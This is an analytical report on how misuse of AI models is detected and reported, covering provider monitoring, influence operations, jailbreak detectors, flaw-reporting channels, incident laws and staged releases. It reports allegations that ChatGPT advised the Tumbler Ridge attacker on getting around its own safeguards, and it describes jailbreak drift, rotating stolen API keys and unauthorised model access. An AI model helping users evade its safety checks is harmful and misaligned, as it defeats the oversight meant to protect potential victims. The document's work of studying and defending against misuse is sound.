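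Privacy protections make a monitoring tool's mistakes harder to find. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. The researchers could see only the final categories and percentages. Some questions that had worked well on a public set of conversations produced misleading categories for the Claude conversations, and nobody could read the originals to check. The protections are also incomplete. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that a local copy of Clio could leak details from invented medical conversations.

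### AI Dungeon

An early case of provider monitoring involved AI Dungeon, a text game by the start-up Latitude. Players type what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. From July 2020 the game used GPT-3, which ran on OpenAI's computers. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that in April 2021 a new OpenAI monitoring system revealed that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

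Players and Latitude's staff knew before OpenAI did. In the game's early months, players had posted warnings that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, which was a fault in the tool. Latitude's staff had already banned players who used the game to produce such scenes, which was misuse. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters but had exempted Latitude, so players could have misused GPT-3 in this way for up to nine months before OpenAI noticed.

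Latitude gives a different account. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the start-up began the safety talks itself, then had to choose between writing a filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and fantasy violence altogether. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI could have made its discovery during those talks.

Latitude's hurried filter worked badly. Players complained that even mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set it off, and many were angry that staff would read their private stories. Techdirt reports that by August, Latitude and OpenAI had agreed to send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of blocking them. This spared players many false alarms, but it left Latitude to deal with whatever those requests produced.

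### The misuse OpenAI did not expect

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviewed the company's first two years of selling access to its models. OpenAI had designed its monitoring mainly for the dangers it anticipated, such as political disinformation and malware. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

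Even when OpenAI anticipated a danger, it could be wrong about the form the danger would take. People had written long misleading articles by hand for influence operations, so OpenAI limited the length of its models' output. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading material were the greater risk. It also admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse on which it had no clear policy.

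The review shows a problem with any monitoring that starts from a list of expected dangers. OpenAI found misuse that was not on its list, but it had to adapt its detection as real cases came in. The review doesn't break down the hundreds of actors by type of misuse, so we can't tell how common each kind was.

### What gave recent operations away

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence about who noticed misuse first. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For each of nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway opinion, Anthropic states how it learned about it. It also rates most of them on a six-point scale of how widely their material spread, with six the widest.

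| Influence operation | How Anthropic learned of it | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda on Central African radio | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Own investigations | 2 |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Own detection | 2 |
| Articles for Russian state media | Own detection | Not given |
| Iranian state propaganda | Own investigations | 3 |
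| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Own investigations | 3 |
| Impersonation by an Iranian opposition group | Own investigations | 2 |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood for the United Arab Emirates | Own investigations | 3 |

Anthropic itself found seven of the nine operations in the table, which suggests that its monitoring works reasonably well against organised groups. However, the label "own investigations" does not specify what first raised suspicion, and an investigation may have started from a news report. The table also omits any operation that neither Anthropic nor an outsider noticed.

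An outside tip led Anthropic to the operation with the highest rating. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material that a local radio station broadcast every day. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, had been studying the station and alerted Anthropic. The user had told Claude to remove anything that made the text look machine-written. The broadcasts sounded like local journalism to listeners, but researchers who knew who had founded the station had reason to look more closely.

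OpenAI noticed a banned user returning to its service and told Anthropic, which then found that a user in Kenya was having Claude write posts in batches of 50. The posts were meant to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people, and some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices.

The Bangladeshi operation was easier for the developer to recognise. One man switched between 29 Claude accounts and used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to order fabricated stories in fixed batches, at least 300 in all. He also wrote that nobody knew the news was fake. A villager who saw one of the resulting videos would have had none of this evidence.

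Companies exchange leads on misuse. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that translated messages for romance scammers, apparently in Cambodia, and shared what it had learned with Meta. Meta then investigated and linked the activity to a newly established scam compound there. In another case, Meta supplied the lead, and OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that may have belonged to a different scam.

A provider can also find an operation late. Anthropic says it stopped the French-run network of fake news sites "early", before it had built a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Its operators had created most of its fake accounts in June and July 2025, so it had existed for at least four months when Anthropic acted.

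Stolen credentials can delay discovery further. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. For a month he used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and rotated them so that his requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. He got into the internal systems of at least 14 of his 42 targets.

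### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Five were pupils, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). The province sued OpenAI in California that September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations beforehand but did not warn the police. The province also argues that one phone call could have prevented the killings (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

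*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that other lawsuits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, of overruling recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the accusation is true, the monitoring worked, but managers decided not to alert the police. Something similar happened at xAI, where workers saw the requests to undress women months before the company restricted Grok.

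It is uncertain whether a call would have stopped the attack. The police would have had to take the warning seriously, have legal grounds to act and act effectively. The province has an interest in saying that a call would probably have stopped it.

The American magazine *Mother Jones* made the conversations public in September. Its article, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), describes a chatbot that advised the attacker. The advice included how to get around the chatbot's safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Follman was still waiting for answers from OpenAI at that point, and The Canadian Press notes that his article does not disclose its sources. If his account is right, a model can help a user avoid the checks meant to catch dangerous conversations.

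OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised, and the company promised safety reforms. The province alleges that OpenAI never delivered them, Tech Times UK reports.

### When should a provider tell the police?

Banning a dangerous person protects the company's service, but the person can still carry out a plan or keep working on it with another chatbot. If the person has told nobody else, the company may be the only one who can warn anybody. This is the main argument for reporting threats readily.

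The main argument against reporting users to the police is the number of false alarms. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel, playing a game or describing their fears. If a provider reported thousands of them, officers would waste time and frighten some innocent people by visiting them. Others might stop confiding in a chatbot or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. AI Dungeon's players were already angry that the company's staff might read their stories.

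These objections apply less to a case that trained staff have read and judged serious. Of the 112 conversations in the earlier example, only the few that still looked dangerous after review would go to the police. Tumbler Ridge was such a case, if the lawsuits are accurate.

Fraud and hacking are easier to report than violent conversations because investigators can often see a crime in progress. For example, Anthropic contacted authorities, other companies and victims about a group of data thieves linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters. To report a violent conversation, a developer has to predict what someone will do. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves much to its own judgement.

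### What providers cannot see

The provider of a hosted model can't monitor open-weight models, though it sometimes sees signs of their use. The people behind the Chinese surveillance tool asked ChatGPT to correct its code and write sales material for it. The code indicated that the tool ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI could ban the accounts, but it could not tell whether anyone was using the tool. If its makers had also used Llama to correct the code, OpenAI would probably never have known about the tool. Fortune reports that the release of Llama accelerated the growth of uncensored chat services, some of which offer sexual role-play about children.

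Users can also divide their work between hosted models, so each provider might see only a harmless-looking part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. The Bangladeshi operator, for instance, had Claude write 1,500 descriptions of images that he probably then generated elsewhere.

A provider does not see where a user sends or publishes a finished text, as with the stories sent to *Clarkesworld*. Anthropic had to search public sources for the channels that showed the Bangladeshi videos, and could not identify all of them.

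Some requests don't look suspicious even when the provider can see the whole conversation. The user in Kenya used the same instructions to write posts for shops as for politics. Fifty cheerful posts about a supermarket are ordinary advertising unless the accounts that publish them are fake, and Claude could not tell from the request whether they were.

Contracts also limit monitoring. Anthropic has agreed not to retain conversations from some trusted organisations, and Tamkin and colleagues excluded these conversations from Clio even in safety investigations. This is a reasonable protection for a hospital or a law firm, but it also means that nobody would find an employee's misuse in Clio's groups.

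Companies also publish only a selection of their cases. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. It has also analysed a much larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But it is impossible to tell from a count of banned accounts how many others Anthropic missed, or how long each banned account had been active.

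Companies have reason to publish their successes, which make them look vigilant, and to keep quiet about warnings they ignored. The most serious allegation about OpenAI's monitoring became public through lawsuits and the press. OpenAI's report of 25 February 2026 came out about two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and its case studies cover scams, influence operations and the targeting of people online.

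## How could warnings from outside reach developers sooner?

Most people who noticed misuse had no obvious way to tell the developer. A parent went to a television station, a Reddit user wrote to a journalist, and Neil Clarke published a blog post. Better channels could help developers learn of misuse sooner, but they can't make a developer act. Someone reading r/deepfakes could have reported the misuse up to 39 days before Samantha Cole did, and someone watching Civitai could have reported it about nine months before 404 Media. A faster warning would have saved almost no time with Grok, because Kenyan users protested within two days and X then took another 247 days to act.

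### Reading public forums

A developer can collect new posts from public forums, search them for its products' names and have an analyst read the unusual ones. The software is cheap, but sorting the posts is expensive. Someone has to read ordinary threads too, because Hughes and colleagues found on the cybercrime forums that a language model's selection can mislead.

Forum posts can also keep a jailbreak detector up to date. In 2023 jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to get from Reddit or Discord to websites, so a developer that read the forums had time to prepare. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured how quickly a detector gets worse without new examples. The researchers combined 3,900 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat and from Shen and colleagues' collection with 19,650 harmless requests to chatbots, all from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2%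 of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications as training labels without anyone checking them. With false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless requests, retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels, which people would have had to supply, did no better.

Self-training works only while jailbreaks change gradually. The researchers also tested the retrained detector on two kinds of jailbreak that software generates automatically and that look nothing like forum posts. It caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, counting only jailbreaks that got a harmful answer.

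A second tool, which tests what a request does rather than how it is worded, caught 51% and 79%. When a model gives a harmful answer, the tool tries ten other harmful questions in place of the original. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the surrounding text is probably a general-purpose jailbreak. The tool raised more false alarms than the detector and missed about 4% of the successful forum jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts.

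The results probably overstate how well the detector works. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 texts, each combined with a different harmful question, so the wording was often not new to the detector. The researchers also excluded jailbreaks that work for only one purpose. The wordings that 4chan users tried in order to get pictures of Taylor Swift may well have been of that kind.

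### A precedent from drug monitoring

Drug researchers were reading users' forums well before chatbots existed. One of their successes involved loperamide, a common diarrhoea medicine that is an opioid but barely reaches the brain at normal doses. In *“I Just Wanted to Tell You That Loperamide WILL WORK”*, Daniulaityte and colleagues (2013) studied posts from 2005 to 2011 on a drug forum. Members described taking far more than the recommended dose, mostly to ease withdrawal from other opioids and sometimes to get high.

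Around 2014, doctors began publishing cases of serious heart problems in people who had taken loperamide this way. The US Food and Drug Administration issued a warning in June 2016, about three years after the forum study and roughly a decade after the earliest posts.

As with r/deepfakes, the forum gave early notice of the practice but not of the harm. Doctors discovered the damage to the heart. The study also concerns a drug that became a public problem. People on such forums discuss many substances that never do, so one success can't show how many false alarms a routine search would raise.

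The European Union's early warning system for new drugs, which dates from 1997, reduces this problem by combining sources. National networks pass on findings from laboratories, hospitals and the police, so analysts can check whether a drug that people talk about has also turned up in seizures or in patients. The developer of a hosted model could likewise compare a forum post with its own logs. If the model were open-weight, the developer would have to ask a hotline or a platform.

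### Objections to watching communities

Most members of these forums have done nothing wrong, and some are children. An analyst who recorded everything on a Discord server for voice-cloning hobbyists would collect many harmless conversations to find a few abusive ones. A developer can limit the intrusion by reading only public posts, looking for techniques that show which safeguard failed, and discarding usernames, which it rarely needs. Scanning pupils' private messages for deepfakes is much harder to justify and might make them even less willing to confide in adults.

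Members may also move to private channels if they learn that a company is watching. This is a real drawback, but quiet reading probably drives fewer people away than a ban such as Reddit's.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. Testing a filter that turns out to work wastes some of an analyst's time. Closing a hobbyist's account over a misunderstood joke does more harm, and a forum post alone is weak grounds for doing so.

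Publicity can teach more people how to misuse a tool. r/deepfakes kept growing after Cole's article, and some newcomers may have heard of it from the press. Security researchers try to avoid this by telling the company privately and publishing once it has fixed the problem. But X rejected a private complaint about Grok and acted only after the abuse had become an international scandal. Anyone who agrees to keep quiet should therefore set a deadline after which they will publish.

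### Hotlines, helplines and schools

Hotlines already handle reports on a huge scale. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes the US system for combating child sexual abuse material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 20 million reports in 2024, or about 55,000 a day. It also shares hashes, short codes computed from known images, which platforms use to find copies among users' uploads. Matching hashes worked well when the same few hundred thousand images kept circulating.

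A generated image is new, so it has no hash on file. In 2023 the center received a million reports in one day for the first time, almost all because of one viral meme, and staff coped only because software could group the copies. A million different generated images would be much harder to group. Kelley and colleagues held workshops with 43 safety specialists, who expected generative tools to outpace existing defences at first and strengthen them later.

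Hotlines have recognised new misuse early, as the Internet Watch Foundation did in 2023. But to warn the right developer, analysts need to know which model made an image, and they often can't tell from the image alone.

Helplines for adult victims have a similar gap. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline runs StopNCII, which computes a hash of the picture on the victim's phone or computer so that participating platforms can block the picture without receiving it. But the hash contains no information about the tool that made the picture.

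Schools often hear of a new app within days of its first use there. In the school cases, reports went to staff, the police, child welfare authorities or a state tipline. None of these is known to have passed the app's name to the companies that distributed it. Telling the maker of a nudify app would be pointless, but an app store or an advertising platform could remove the app. A tipline could send them the app's name and a link without identifying any child. Because the store would check the app and not the pupil, a false accusation against a pupil would do little damage.

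### Flaw reports and bug bounties

Outside researchers often find a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, and then struggle to work out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports.

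The same flaw can affect several models, as with the ChatGPT jailbreak that also worked on Grok. Even so, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A researcher who wants to warn every developer has to fill in a different form for each company.

FLARE-AI is an attempt at a single form for reporting AI flaws. It has six required fields and starts with three questions: whether anyone has already been harmed, whether a malicious person could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because in some countries even sending the evidence is a crime. Otherwise, the reporter can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

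Several organisations have promised to accept these reports, and security researchers have tested prototypes on flaws they had found earlier. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or quicker repairs. Most of the experts consulted were from North America and Europe, and the form probably suits a security researcher better than a woman in Nairobi who has found an altered picture under her post.

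Outside testers also take legal risks. Testing a safeguard usually means trying to get past it, which breaks the terms of service of companies such as X. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and others, proposed standard flaw reports, shared infrastructure for distributing them and a "safe harbour". Under a safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people or close their accounts for testing its systems in good faith. Some companies' disclosure policies offer partial protection, but a company can't promise immunity from criminal law.

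Bug bounties pay people to report flaws. They suit flaws with a clear technical boundary, which misuse often lacks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' bounty and disclosure policies, points out that AI vulnerabilities fall outside traditional ideas of a security threat, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt-based attack but accepts only three in its bounty programme, and it sends reports of prohibited content elsewhere.

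A bounty can therefore reward someone who finds a way past a filter, but it would probably have paid Clarke nothing for noticing machine-written stories. Most of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues counted relied on ordinary capabilities, so bounties may not cover it. Bounties also attract people who want the money but have found nothing, as the maintainers of curl learned.

### Researchers' access to platform data

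Researchers can search for misuse themselves if platforms let them collect enough data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must give qualified researchers access to data already public on their services. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, tried to use this right to build a system for detecting promotion of nudify apps.

Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, reports that companies responded differently to AlgorithmWatch's requests for data. Apple and Google gave it access to app store data fairly readily, and its tests suggested that blatant nudify apps were hard to find there. (The app at Radnor still came from Apple's store.) Meta imposed burdensome conditions, some of which made it harder to report prohibited material. X refused the June 2025 request with a standard text it had also sent to many other applicants, and didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's complaint.

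At the end of 2025, six months after X's refusal, the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Access probably would not have exposed the misuse of Grok any sooner, because AlgorithmWatch was looking for other tools and anyone on X could already see the requests to Grok. It would have helped more with counting the requests and showing that they were increasing. It would not help with private chatbot conversations, which the right to public data does not cover.

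### Legal duties to report

Reporting laws apply to developers, so they mainly help pass a warning on after a company has received it. Their thresholds also exclude most of the misuse in the cases above.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A "catastrophic risk" under the act involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through particular routes such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Developers must also report some incidents in which they lose control of a model or someone steals its files. The text published by the New York State Senate gives them 72 hours to report, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious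 injury.

The Grok images would probably not count as such an incident, however many there were, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, probably wouldn't either. According to the New York State Senate's amended version, legislators wanted reports for a different purpose, which was to help the government monitor threatening new capabilities.

IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that members of the public will also be able to report incidents to the state. This gives outsiders an official channel, though only for disasters. Bot Mutiny says the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy makes it harder for imitators to learn from a report, but it also keeps the warning from other developers. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports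 through a platform that financial regulators already use.

California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law, includes among its open questions how the state should sort the reports it receives. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's AI. In November the governor's office published next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these are not yet law. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

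The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so its definition could cover sexual deepfakes more easily than the American definitions do. But the AI Act's main reporting duty concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. A general image generator doesn't become high-risk just because people misuse it. A separate duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models.

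| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | "Without undue delay" |
| EU, researchers' access to public platform data | In force | – |
| California, critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York, critical safety incidents | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 in imminent danger |
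| Sharing of reports between American states | Proposed | – |
| International alerts under the Paris Call | Promised in general terms | None set |

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six states and ten companies as the first signatories, and others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or xAI.

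The signatories describe rapid alerts as essential but have not set up a system for them. They recognise the value of sharing information about serious cyber incidents, loss of control over AI and other early signs of serious harm, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A new way of abusing women with an image model would qualify only if "serious harm" were interpreted broadly.

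Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could matter more for misuse. At xAI, for example, workers saw the requests to undress people months before the surge. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Paris Call too weak. The criticism seems fair, since the call sets no deadline for any alert.

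### Which warnings get attention first?

If all these channels worked well, regulators and developers would receive more reports than they could check. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a supervisor in this position. Each month it receives an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts, and it can do about half the work they require.

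Every report has a potential damage *d* and an accessibility *a* between 0 and 1, which measures how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. Its priority is ln(1 + *a* × *d*). Suppose a user reports a common problem with *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 100, and an expert reports an obscure one with *a* = 0.3 and *d* = 1,000. The priorities are about 4.4 and 5.7, so the expert's report goes first. The logarithm keeps extreme cases from dominating completely.

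The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each of four rules.

| Rule | Average potential damage of the reports handled | What it tends to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | Severe problems, which wait behind minor ones |
| Random choice | 205 | Severe problems, as above |
| Highest priority first | 559 | Ordinary users' reports |
| Priority balanced with variety | 458 | Some users' reports, though it covers more kinds of risk |

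The sources could then react, and those the supervisor ignored sent fewer reports. Under the priority rules, experts reported more and users less, and problems with content moderation came back because nobody was dealing with them. A supervisor could wrongly conclude from the reports it received that these problems had become rare.

The preference for experts follows largely from assumptions made by Cebrian and colleagues. They scaled the damage in experts' reports to 500 and in users' reports to 100. They also assumed that experts never report problems with privacy, misinformation or content moderation, and that users never report security flaws. They chose these values to resemble earlier studies and did not measure them.

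Their test on real data provides little evidence either way. They applied the rules to 152,296 ChatGPT conversations with toxic content and estimated the damage from how toxic the language was, so a polite letter that a swindler could send to a pensioner would score close to zero.

The simulation is still a useful warning about scoring rules. The Kenyan protests of May 2025 were users' complaints about content moderation, the kind of report that a priority rule leaves until later. A supervisor could set aside part of each week for users' reports regardless of their scores, or treat a cluster of similar complaints from one country as a single serious case.

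## Does staged release reveal misuse in time to act?

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, watches for misuse, and then decides whether to give more people access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), an overview of ways to release AI systems, explains that the time between stages is for reducing risk, for example by monitoring malicious users and studying possible harms.

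### GPT-2

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or mass-produce abusive posts, so it published four versions of increasing size over nine months (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), came out in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November.

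These stages differed more in the power of the model than in the number of users. Anyone could download each version once it was released, and a few partner organisations could study the larger ones in advance. One partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology. The experiment showed how extremists could use the model but gave no evidence of whether any were using it.

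OpenAI had no logs of what people did with the GPT-2 files they downloaded, so its staff watched websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse of the model, including a few with explicit plans, but no actual misuse. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Most of these people seemed to know little about the technology, and the researchers thought press coverage had prompted the discussion. Later conversations about spam and phishing did not lead to any code that OpenAI could find.

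Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method would miss skilled groups, such as state agencies, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. They also expected that an easy public interface would eventually let unskilled people misuse language models, as FakeApp had done for face-swapping, but they could not predict when. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years after the last version of GPT-2, and within three months machine-written stories were overwhelming *Clarkesworld*. The quiet forums of 2019 were reasonable evidence about GPT-2, but not about what people would do with a better model that needed no programming.

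Critics thought OpenAI was being too cautious. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech, accused the company of hype and of obstructing other scientists' work. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar system to study fake news, argued that defenders needed large models because a model that generates text is also good at detecting its own output. Their largest model detected text generated by models in its own family with 92% accuracy.

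OpenAI's results weaken the argument about detection. Its staff trained a different kind of model to recognise text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. They needed samples of GPT-2's writing, but a developer can publish samples without publishing the model, as OpenAI did in May 2019.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and admitted people gradually from a waiting list, which it dropped in September. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI also reported filtering sexual images out of the training data, blocking explicit requests and celebrities' names, checking the finished pictures and suspending suspicious users. Researchers still got DALL-E 2 to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual deepfakes of particular people.

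Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's files four months after DALL-E 2's announcement, and hobbyist communities were soon making such images. OpenAI's waiting list may not explain the difference, because the two models also differed in their training data, their filters, and whether users could modify them. If OpenAI had admitted everyone in April with the same precautions, the result might have been similar.

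Stability AI also staged the release of Stable Diffusion. It first offered a hosted model, and someone leaked the files 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Even without the leak, a hosted test could not have revealed the most damaging misuse, because that required changing the model. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let people teach an image model a person's appearance from three to five photographs, but users of a hosted test could not have applied it.

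The evidence about DALL-E 2 is also one-sided, because only OpenAI could see users' requests. The contrast suggests that hosting and safeguards prevented a good deal of abuse, but it can't isolate the effect of admitting people slowly.

### Sora 2's invitations

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025 with an invitation-only app for people in the United States and Canada. New users received invitations to pass on, and people downloaded the app more than a million times in under five days.

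The app let living people decide who could use their likeness but had no such protection for historical figures. Users quickly made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Robin Williams, some of them demeaning. Within a week, Williams's daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of him. OpenAI blocked videos of King on 16 October after his estate complained.

The response came 16 days after launch, faster than in most of the cases in which a developer acted. The invitations probably contributed little to this speed, because people could see the videos in a public feed and on other social media, and OpenAI could change the hosted model for everyone. The number of users also grew as fast as people passed on invitations, so OpenAI had hardly any pause in which to decide whether to continue.

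### Restricted hacking models

In 2026, developers began limiting access to models that were unusually good at hacking. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access.

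Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. People checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated as serious, and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

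Anthropic learned a lot about repairing software from this stage but very little about misuse, because it had chosen organisations with strong reasons to protect their systems. Good behaviour by Apple's security staff doesn't show how an extortion gang would use the same model.

The restriction also failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since its announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. A person familiar with the group said its members had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. Anthropic is not known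 to have noticed the intruders before reporters did, two weeks after the launch.

OpenAI followed a similar plan in November with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It first released the model to a small number of approved customers, out of concern that the model could greatly increase cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). In tests on 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities, the model wrote working attacks for 948, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026).

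### Twelve days for Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot began offering its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps on 23 October 2026 and published the model's files on 4 November. Moonshot was the only host for those 12 days, which is as long as Stable Diffusion was hosted before it leaked.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had already acted on one risk by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. The cut was worthwhile, but the released model was still much better at hacking than K3.

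Moonshot apparently did not treat the 12 days as a test that the model could fail. On launch day, it promised on its Kimi website to release the files by 4 November, so it would have had to break a public promise to withhold them if users had found something alarming. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the files appeared. Outsiders could not test the safeguards properly until it was too late to withdraw the model.

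### Stages inside OpenAI

Some stages take place before the public has access. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how a few staff members tried a model designed for long tasks. It behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then let a limited group use the model again.

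In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a general procedure for releasing models in stages, which EconoTimes summarises in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A model moves from research to use by employees and then to outside users, and it must pass a safety review before each move. Reviewers consider alerts from employees' use before a public release, and outsiders test the most capable models and their protection against misuse. OpenAI held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

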